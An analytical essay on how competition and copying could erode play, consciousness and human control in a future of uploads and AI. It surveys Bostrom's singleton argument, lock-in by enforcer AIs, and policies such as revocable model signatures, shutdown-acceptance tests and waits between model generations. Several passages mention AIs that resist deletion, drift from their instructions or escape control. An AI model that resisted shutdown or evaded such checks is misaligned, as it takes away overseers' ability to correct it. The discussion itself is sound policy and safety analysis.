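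Jan Kulveit, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers an evolutionary explanation of the belief. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build AI while fearing its effects are under psychological strain, and that ideas that relieve this strain spread among them. Believing in succession lets them feel that they are heroes and that the future will be good. This may explain why the idea is popular in some circles, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

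### Experience, and the human way of life

A simpler standard is that only experience matters. Its supporters argue that nothing can be good or bad unless it is good or bad for someone, and that a being without experiences can't benefit or suffer from anything. By this standard, conscious machines would matter, and a world without conscious beings would have no value. It also implies that a galaxy of identical, blissful minds would be as good as a varied civilisation with the same total happiness, which many people find hard to believe.

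People can also value human life in particular. Most parents would not exchange their child for a happier or more talented one, and they don't need to prove that theirs is the best. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued more generally that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. His argument supports keeping human communities alive, but it gives little reason to fill the galaxy with them. Someone who accepted it might be content with the second row of the earlier table.

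### Three test cases

The table applies each position, in its simplest form, to three possible futures.

| Position | Conscious minds that never play | Minds with unfamiliar pleasures | Intelligent systems with no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only experience matters | No loss if they are as happy as we are | No loss | Total loss |
| Human values are many and fragile | Serious loss | Possibly a great gain | Almost total loss |
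| We should accept strange descendants | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if they count as descendants |
| Capability makes successors worthy | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Human life matters in itself | Loss | Loss if they replace people | Loss |

If the minds in the first case enjoy their work, as McCluskey thinks they could, the remaining objection is that their lives are narrow. A scientist who never plays because she loves her research may have an excellent life. But she lives among people who joke, dance and raise children, and a world where nobody could do any of those things would have lost something, even if everyone in it were like her. Part of the reason to preserve play is therefore to preserve variety across a civilisation.

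Unfamiliar pleasures are harder to judge because we can't sample them. Someone from the thirteenth century might see no point in a crossword, and we might see no point in what our descendants enjoy. We could learn more from whether the new minds' pleasures are varied and respond to anything real, and whether the minds care about one another, than from whether they approve of their own lives. A person who edits their brain into permanent bliss will approve of that too. These criteria reflect our values, but minds with different tastes could still meet them.

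The third case produces the most agreement. It is acceptable only on positions that ignore experience, and many defenders of succession would add consciousness as a condition. Carlsmith knows a few people who see a weaker link between consciousness and moral importance, but he describes their view as fringe. Without a reliable test for experience, however, a civilisation might never find out that it had suffered this loss.

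### Room for moral progress

Almost everyone now considers some past changes in values, such as the rejection of slavery, to be improvements. Aristotle defended slavery, and if the Greeks of his time had been able to make their values permanent, they would have preserved that view too. Our own values probably contain mistakes as well, as the philosopher Will MacAskill said in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026). He warned that trying to lock in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors that we can't yet see.

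Yudkowsky also wants values to improve, but he argues that improvement requires a standard, and that the only standard people have is the one in their own minds. People can still change a particular moral belief by appealing to other values they share. Opponents of slavery, for example, could appeal to the sympathy and fairness that slave-owners already extended to some people, and argue that everyone deserved them.

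We might therefore judge a change by how it came about, and trust it more if people were persuaded by reasons than if it spread because it helped its adopters compete. This is useful evidence, but it can't settle whether the change is a loss, because natural selection probably produced love without anyone's approval, and people have reasoned their way into terrible doctrines.

It also matters whether a change can be undone. A society that gives up music can take it up again if its members can still enjoy it and are free to try. If they have lost sympathy, curiosity or consciousness, they may be unable to recognise the mistake and have no wish to correct it. Those losses deserve much more caution than a change in customs, even if we expect many of our present opinions to turn out wrong.

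### Whose catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that the usual definitions of existential risk include disputed answers to these questions. Bostrom's definition refers to humanity's potential for desirable development, so someone has to decide what is desirable. Cremer and Kemp trace the field's most influential answer to three beliefs: that enhanced or digital beings could have far better lives than ours, that it is best to create as much total well-being as possible, and that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything else.

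Few people hold all three. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also point out that on Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would.

Their objection is especially relevant to drift because drift might leave more minds than ever. We could count the deaths from a nuclear war without a theory of value, but we can't say that anything has gone wrong after evolutionary drift until we say what matters.

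This objection most weakens the claim that a shrinking share would be a disaster. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10<sup>38</sup> simulated conscious beings per century. Anyone who counts all those possible lives will see a society confined to its original holdings as an almost total loss, while people who don't may see nothing wrong with it.

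The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't know whether we are safe until we have decided which futures to avoid. However, they accept that there are some futures almost nobody would want, and suggest that identifying those may be easier than agreeing on an ideal. A world without any experience is a strong candidate, while a world without play is a weaker one because people who care only about happiness could accept it.

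They also recommend studying how likely an outcome is separately from how bad it would be. Researchers could then estimate how likely it is that copied minds would stop playing, even if they disagreed about whether that would be a catastrophe. Researchers who called it an existential risk would have to state which values they were assuming.

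## Ways to steer evolution, and their dangers

Bostrom thinks people could prevent the loss of play or consciousness, because no fundamental principle stops us from intervening in our own evolution. But people would have to act together, because if only some of them kept their pastimes and inner lives, the rest would eventually outcompete them.

He sees only two possible solutions. People could prevent fitness-maximisers from arising, or they could change the conditions of success so that eudaemonic agents leave the most copies.

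### Keeping unwanted variants out

Copying errors are relatively easy to control, because an upload could check each copy before running it. If 1 copy in a million contained an error, and each of three independent checks missed 1 error in 1,000, only about 1 copy in 10<sup>15</sup> would run with an undetected error. Engineers could also encrypt the design of a self-copying machine so that a random change would almost certainly destroy it. Biological parents could scan embryos for mutations, or clone themselves to avoid reshuffling their genes.

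But minds can also change without copying errors. An upload that combines modules from several brains, or enhances its memory or emotions, might behave in ways nobody predicted. Someone might grow up to be a fitness-maximiser, or be persuaded to become one. To prevent all this, a society might have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and social reform. Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

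He suggests that "safety pacts" might help. Before an upload modified itself, it would give agents it trusted the power to reverse the change if they thought its earlier self would have disapproved. The overseer could be a copy of the upload made beforehand. This should work well against sudden changes, such as an upload losing interest in its friends overnight. Gradual change is harder to catch. An overseer copied just before the latest modification would compare two nearly identical minds, and a series of such overseers might approve a million small steps. An overseer copied at the very start would notice the total change, but it might also reject wisdom the upload had gained since.

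Even perfect safeguards against new variants would fail if some people already wanted to give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and Bostrom assumes that some do. If everyone else left 5 per cent fewer copies per generation, one such person among 10 billion would have as many descendants as all the others combined after about 450 generations, or 15 months at one generation a day. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove these people from the population, so he gives prevention only a supporting role. For example, governments might ban powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

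### Changing what pays

The alternative is to change which types succeed. A government could ban outsourcing, but Bostrom considers this crude and expensive, because in his scenario outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds.

Suppose a playful, conscious mind earns 90 units a day and one that has outsourced everything earns 100. If each kind makes up half the population, taxing every outsourcer 5 units and giving the money to the playful minds leaves everyone with 95. If only a tenth of minds are playful, a tax of 1 unit is enough to equalize incomes, because nine taxpayers support each recipient. If nine tenths are playful, the tax has to be 9 units. So the smaller the playful share of the population, the smaller the tax on each outsourcer needed to keep that share from shrinking.

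A tax also preserves the most useful outsourcing. If renting one module saves an upload 40 units and renting another saves 2, a tax of 5 units per module will discourage only the second purchase. But the amount saved doesn't necessarily reflect what the upload loses. If the upload's consciousness depended on the faculty that the first module replaces, the tax would allow the damaging purchase and stop the harmless one. To set the right rates, an authority would have to know which faculties matter.

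Another option is to limit what non-eudaemonic agents may own. If unconscious machines could not keep their earnings, they could not spend them on copying themselves. Their owners could still spend the money on making copies, so the rule would achieve little if the owners cared only about growth.

Bostrom would not apply such measures to every non-eudaemonic agent, because many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to people today.

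### Why markets might not protect what people value

People who value play or conscious company could pay for these things themselves. Governments today see no special need to tax investment to get people to spend more on enjoyment now, and a free market might strike the right balance between enjoyment and growth in future too. Bostrom doubts this because property may be insecure, preferences may change, and people may leave others to pay.

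Insecure property favours the more productive side. Eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers could steal from each other, but Bostrom expects the eudaemonic agents to lose more than they gain.

Changes in preferences could do as much damage as theft. If 1 in 1,000 eudaemonic agents turned into a fitness-maximiser in each generation and none changed back, half of the eudaemonic population would be gone after about 700 generations, even if both types multiplied equally fast. To prevent this, at least as many fitness-maximisers would have to become eudaemonic.

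Free-riding is a problem because everyone who wants eudaemonic life to continue benefits if it does, whether or not they contributed. Suppose a million people would each give 10 units to guarantee its survival, but only 1 unit is needed from each. One person's unit makes about a millionth of the difference, so the benefit to that person is only 0.00001 units. If everybody reasons this way, nobody contributes, although each would gain 9 units if they all agreed to contribute.

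A national government could solve the free-rider problem at home by taxing everyone. But governments compete too, and a country that paid for play might fall behind one that didn't.

### The argument for a singleton

A local power can control evolution within its borders, but selection still acts on the powers themselves. Suppose two powers start out equally large, and one grows by 10 per cent per generation while the other supports play and grows by 9 per cent. After 100 generations, the second power has 29 per cent of their combined resources, and after 500 it has 1 per cent. Bostrom adds that leaders who foresaw this decline might cut their support for play long before a rival overtook them. He concludes that only a singleton could protect eudaemonic types permanently, because it would have no external competitors.

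Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* gives farming as a historical precedent. Farming produced more food from the same land than foraging did, so farming populations grew faster and could defeat their neighbours. They took over most of the world's land even though early farmers had more infectious disease and lived worse in many other ways. This shows that competition can spread a way of life that few people would have chosen. But farmers did not lose the capacity for play or love, and some of their descendants eventually became much better off than any forager.

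The argument for a singleton assumes that protecting valued traits reduces a power's growth. Bostrom accepts that a local power could keep a policy that maximised its total productivity, but he thinks a policy that favoured eudaemonic activities could not do this. Whether he is right about play depends on whether it makes a population less productive. If workers who play are more inventive, competition between countries might spread policies that support play.

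It also assumes that a faster-growing power can eventually take over from a slower one. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill, gives a reason to doubt this. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first might keep it indefinitely, even against a more productive neighbour. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage because attackers found new methods. Attackers would run out of new methods if civilisation ever invented every important weapon. Once powers had claimed all the star systems they could reach, they could no longer gain much by growing faster, and a playful power could keep what it had.

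Finally, the argument assumes that rivals can't bind themselves to stop competing. Bostrom questions this in what he calls a detour. In a war for resources, eudaemonic agents could form alliances with non-eudaemonic ones. Advanced minds might also be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. Coalitions would then bargain for members, and some eudaemonic agents might get a good deal from the side that eventually won. They would then be permanently safe because their allies couldn't betray them.

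Bostrom replies that the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, and that creating one directly would avoid the war. His definition of a singleton is very broad, covering a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, and even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. An arms treaty that every power obeyed permanently might qualify. This breadth makes it easier to defend the claim that only a singleton could control evolution, but it also weakens the claim as support for a world government in particular. A world of separate powers that can all defend themselves is a better counterexample to the claim, because it needs no common authority.

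A singleton would also have to control colonists many light years away. Bostrom suggests giving all of them a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass this desire on, with checks that become stricter as technology improves. If each new generation had a 1 per cent chance of losing the desire, a line of colonies would have a 63 per cent chance of losing it within 100 generations. If the chance started at 1 per cent and halved with each generation, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent for ever.

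### Permanent oppression and permanent mistakes

Bostrom warned that a singleton might reduce some risks while increasing others, including that of a permanent global tyranny. Past tyrannies ended partly because dictators died, subordinates rebelled or foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how advanced AI could let a regime escape these limits.

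As Forethought summarises their argument, a dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution and give it control over the police and army, which might consist largely of machines. The regime would store copies of the AI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Later AIs might drift from the constitution as they learned, so the regime would periodically reload the original to check them, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

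Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world is "locked in" once an event has greatly reduced the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. Society can still change in other ways. For example, a government might change its policies every year but never adopt a value that its founders had excluded.

Forethought adds other routes to permanent power. If Stalin had been able to upload himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with his own copies. A regime that designed its citizens could make them endorse it, and would then hardly need to watch them. Short-term power could also become permanent in stages. A government sure of ten years in office might use them to secure another 20, and then use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". His personal judgement is that the variance in how valuable the future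 might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

Many of the tools a singleton would use to protect play, such as exact copying, loyal enforcers and designed desires, could make a tyranny last just as long. That tyranny could be worse than Bostrom's uninhabited society, which contains no suffering. Suppose a good future is worth 100, and open competition has a 30 per cent chance of producing an uninhabited one worth nothing. Open competition then has an expected value of 70. A singleton that removed this risk but had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny would have an expected value of 80 if the tyranny were also worth nothing, but 60 if it were worth minus 100. The choice depends heavily on the real figures, which nobody knows.

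A well-meaning singleton could lock in a mistake too. If it relied on the wrong theory of consciousness, it might tax conscious minds and subsidise unconscious ones, and nobody outside it would be free to try another policy. Hanson wants more variety and competition among cultures, so he would find a singleton a poor remedy for cultural drift.

Bostrom answers part of this worry by noting that a singleton could be minimal, letting people experiment and intervening only if a development threatened its constitution. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) favours preventing autocracy, making commitments explicitly temporary, agreeing on how to govern space, and considering rights for AIs. Temporary commitments reduce the danger of a permanent mistake, but they also limit the protection. If an agreement to preserve play expired after 50 years and one large power refused to renew it, the competition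 would resume.

### Can patience replace a singleton?

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good*, doubts that open competition would eliminate good values. He argues that selection favours patience, and that patient agents can have almost any ultimate aim. Someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy people would gather resources first, just as a rival would, and use them for that aim later. Starting sooner would let the rival expand unchecked.

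The same thing happens with money. If two investors each earn 3 per cent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a third of the earnings, the first will be about 17,000 times as rich as the second after 1,000 years. The richer investor could be selfish or altruistic. Christiano thinks that most people's selfish preferences are about the near future, while their preferences about the distant future are mostly altruistic. If so, patience would tend to give altruists more influence.

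He gives two reasons why this has not happened so far. Animals, including humans, don't usually plan over long periods, so they evolved direct drives to eat, compete and reproduce. People also can't reliably pass their values on to their children or to the staff of a foundation. Machines that planned well and copied their values exactly would remove both limits.

A reader objected that such machines might not arrive before values had changed a great deal, might not have altruistic values, and might be less efficient than rivals built differently. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought the chance that people would manage it was between 50 and 90 per cent.

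Christiano's argument also makes selection neutral between aims, which is less protection than it may seem. A patient mind that wants to fill a galaxy with its own copies competes just as well as one that wants to fill it with friends. The outcome therefore depends on which aims are common at the start and whether they survive unchanged. Christiano accepts that self-interest alone might lead to a future in which nearly all resources support automation that experiences nothing. He relies on altruists to prevent this, and expects them to create most of the future's value even if they control only 1 per cent of its resources.

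### What it costs to carry values into space

A patient civilisation would still have to take its values with it. Shulman argued in a 2012 blog post that this would barely slow its expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations racing to settle the universe, one that wants to create happy lives and one that wants only to expand. Both send self-copying probes that carry an AI, maps of the sky and a huge library of technical knowledge. An instruction to create happy lives later might add a billionth to the stored data. Since data would be a small part of a probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. After the faster probe travelled 10 billion light years, the slower one would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a gap that would be negligible compared with the effects of accidents such as meteorite impacts.

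Whether such a handicap matters depends on how often it recurs. If a lineage leaves a fraction $c$ fewer copies than its rival in each round, its size relative to the rival after $n$ rounds is

$$(1-c)^n \approx e^{-cn}$$

so the loss is small as long as $c$ times $n$ is well below 1.

| Handicap per round | Relative size after 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
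| 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | Almost nothing |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.9999% |

A single race to settle the universe would have a limited number of rounds, because space is expanding and probes can only reach galaxies within some billions of light years. If they covered 10 billion light years in hops of 10 million, the race would last 1,000 rounds. A handicap of 1 in 10,000 per hop would leave a lineage about 90 per cent as large as its rival, but a handicap of 1 in 100 would leave it with almost nothing.

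The race also has to end, because colonies behind the frontier could switch from expansion to happy lives only if nobody could easily take their territory. If they had to compete with their neighbours for ever, $n$ would keep growing and any constant handicap would eventually be fatal. One of Shulman's readers added that waiting so long would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

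His argument applies well to consciousness, because the probes don't need to be conscious themselves as long as they carry instructions for creating conscious minds at the end. McCluskey imagines sending unconscious machines to hold a few galaxies until he has made enough genuine copies of himself to fill them. The plan would go badly if he died or lost control of the machines before then.

But values might disappear before any probe left. At one generation a day, copied minds competing on Earth would go through more generations in three years than the probes in this example would in billions of years. The race to launch probes might also start soon. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output could power small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every reachable galaxy. If defenders then have the advantage, whoever launches first may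 determine how most of the universe is used.

### Tolerating a few violations

McCluskey proposes a less demanding form of coordination. Most laws aim to keep crime tolerably low rather than prevent it completely, and punishing drunk drivers has worked better than outlawing alcohol. Similarly, a civilisation could tolerate violations of its agreements in 1 or 2 per cent of the universe and suppress the violators if they became common. It might even let a whole planet go unregulated and inspect only the information that left it.

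The faster violators spread, the sooner the authorities would have to act. If violators leave twice as many copies as everyone else, they grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in under 7 generations. If everyone else leaves 5 per cent fewer copies than violators do, this takes 90 generations. If the difference is 0.1 per cent, it takes about 4,600 generations, or more than 12 years at one generation a day. The approach is therefore most promising when the valued trait only slightly reduces the number of copies its bearers leave.

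It also requires someone to count the violators. Authorities could probably estimate how many minds never play, but without a test for consciousness they would not know when unconscious minds had passed 1 per cent. Repeated crackdowns would select for violators that are good at hiding, much as incomplete clean-ups would select for AIs that resist deletion. In McCluskey's own examples, governments phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but have had less clear success with carbon emissions, nuclear weapons and steroids in sport.

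### What present AI policies would protect

Some current proposals would regulate how AI systems reproduce and improve, though nobody has yet proposed a tax on outsourced consciousness to a parliament. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to control replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures to work against deception and loss of control. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues compared the situation with the one before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how new animal diseases could reach people and stricter regulation could have restricted those routes.

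Rana and Singh turn this into specific rules. Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each system's ancestry, including its instructions, memories, tools and any models merged to make it. Agents could not obtain cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature, and if its developer revoked the signature, computers that checked signatures would refuse to run that variant. Developers would also test beforehand whether an agent still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. These rules would be easiest to enforce on large companies and much harder to enforce on anyone who had downloaded a model and ignored the signatures.

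Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow the process instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation would also set a "speed limit" on AI improving itself and regulate the pace of the most advanced development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

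The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build better ones. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, though this period could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

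Critics consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. He optimistically assumes that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, and a 90-day wait to about a year and a half.

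A wait lengthens each generation without changing what selection favours. If a generation of models takes 100 days and a valued trait has a 5 per cent handicap, the trait would fall from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in about 49 years. A 14-day wait would extend this to 56 years, and a 90-day wait to 93. The extra time would help only if people used it to find out what they were losing and changed what they selected for.

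Amodei's plan also illustrates Bostrom's point about local powers, because each step removes competition at one level and leaves it at the next. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he wants a law that binds his competitors. He also wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China.

Amodei does think competition can sometimes reward caution. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. This is a small, voluntary change to the fitness function. Mowshowitz (2026) likes the effect in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but objects that Anthropic's own racing to stay ahead also encourages others to race, and that its best practices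 are still badly inadequate.

| Proposal | Human control | Play | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI replication (Müller and colleagues) | Protects it if enforcement is nearly complete | Helps indirectly by limiting copies | No direct protection |
| Ancestry records and revocable variants (Rana and Singh) | Makes it easier to trace and stop dangerous systems | Helps only if someone tests for play | Helps only with a test for experience |
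| Waits between generations (Amodei) | Gives people more time to check | Delays a loss | Delays a loss |
| Taxes and subsidies (Bostrom) | No direct protection | Protects it if officials can recognise play | Protects it only with a test for experience |

Limits on replication would help preserve play more than their proponents intended. The all-work scenario requires that nobody restrict the number of copies. If people did restrict it, income would not have to fall to subsistence, but they could still choose to copy only the systems that worked hardest for the least money.

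Records of ancestry could help restore lost consciousness if developers also kept the old versions. If researchers one day devised a reliable test for consciousness, they could run it on each stored ancestor, find the change that removed consciousness, and restart the line from the version before that change.
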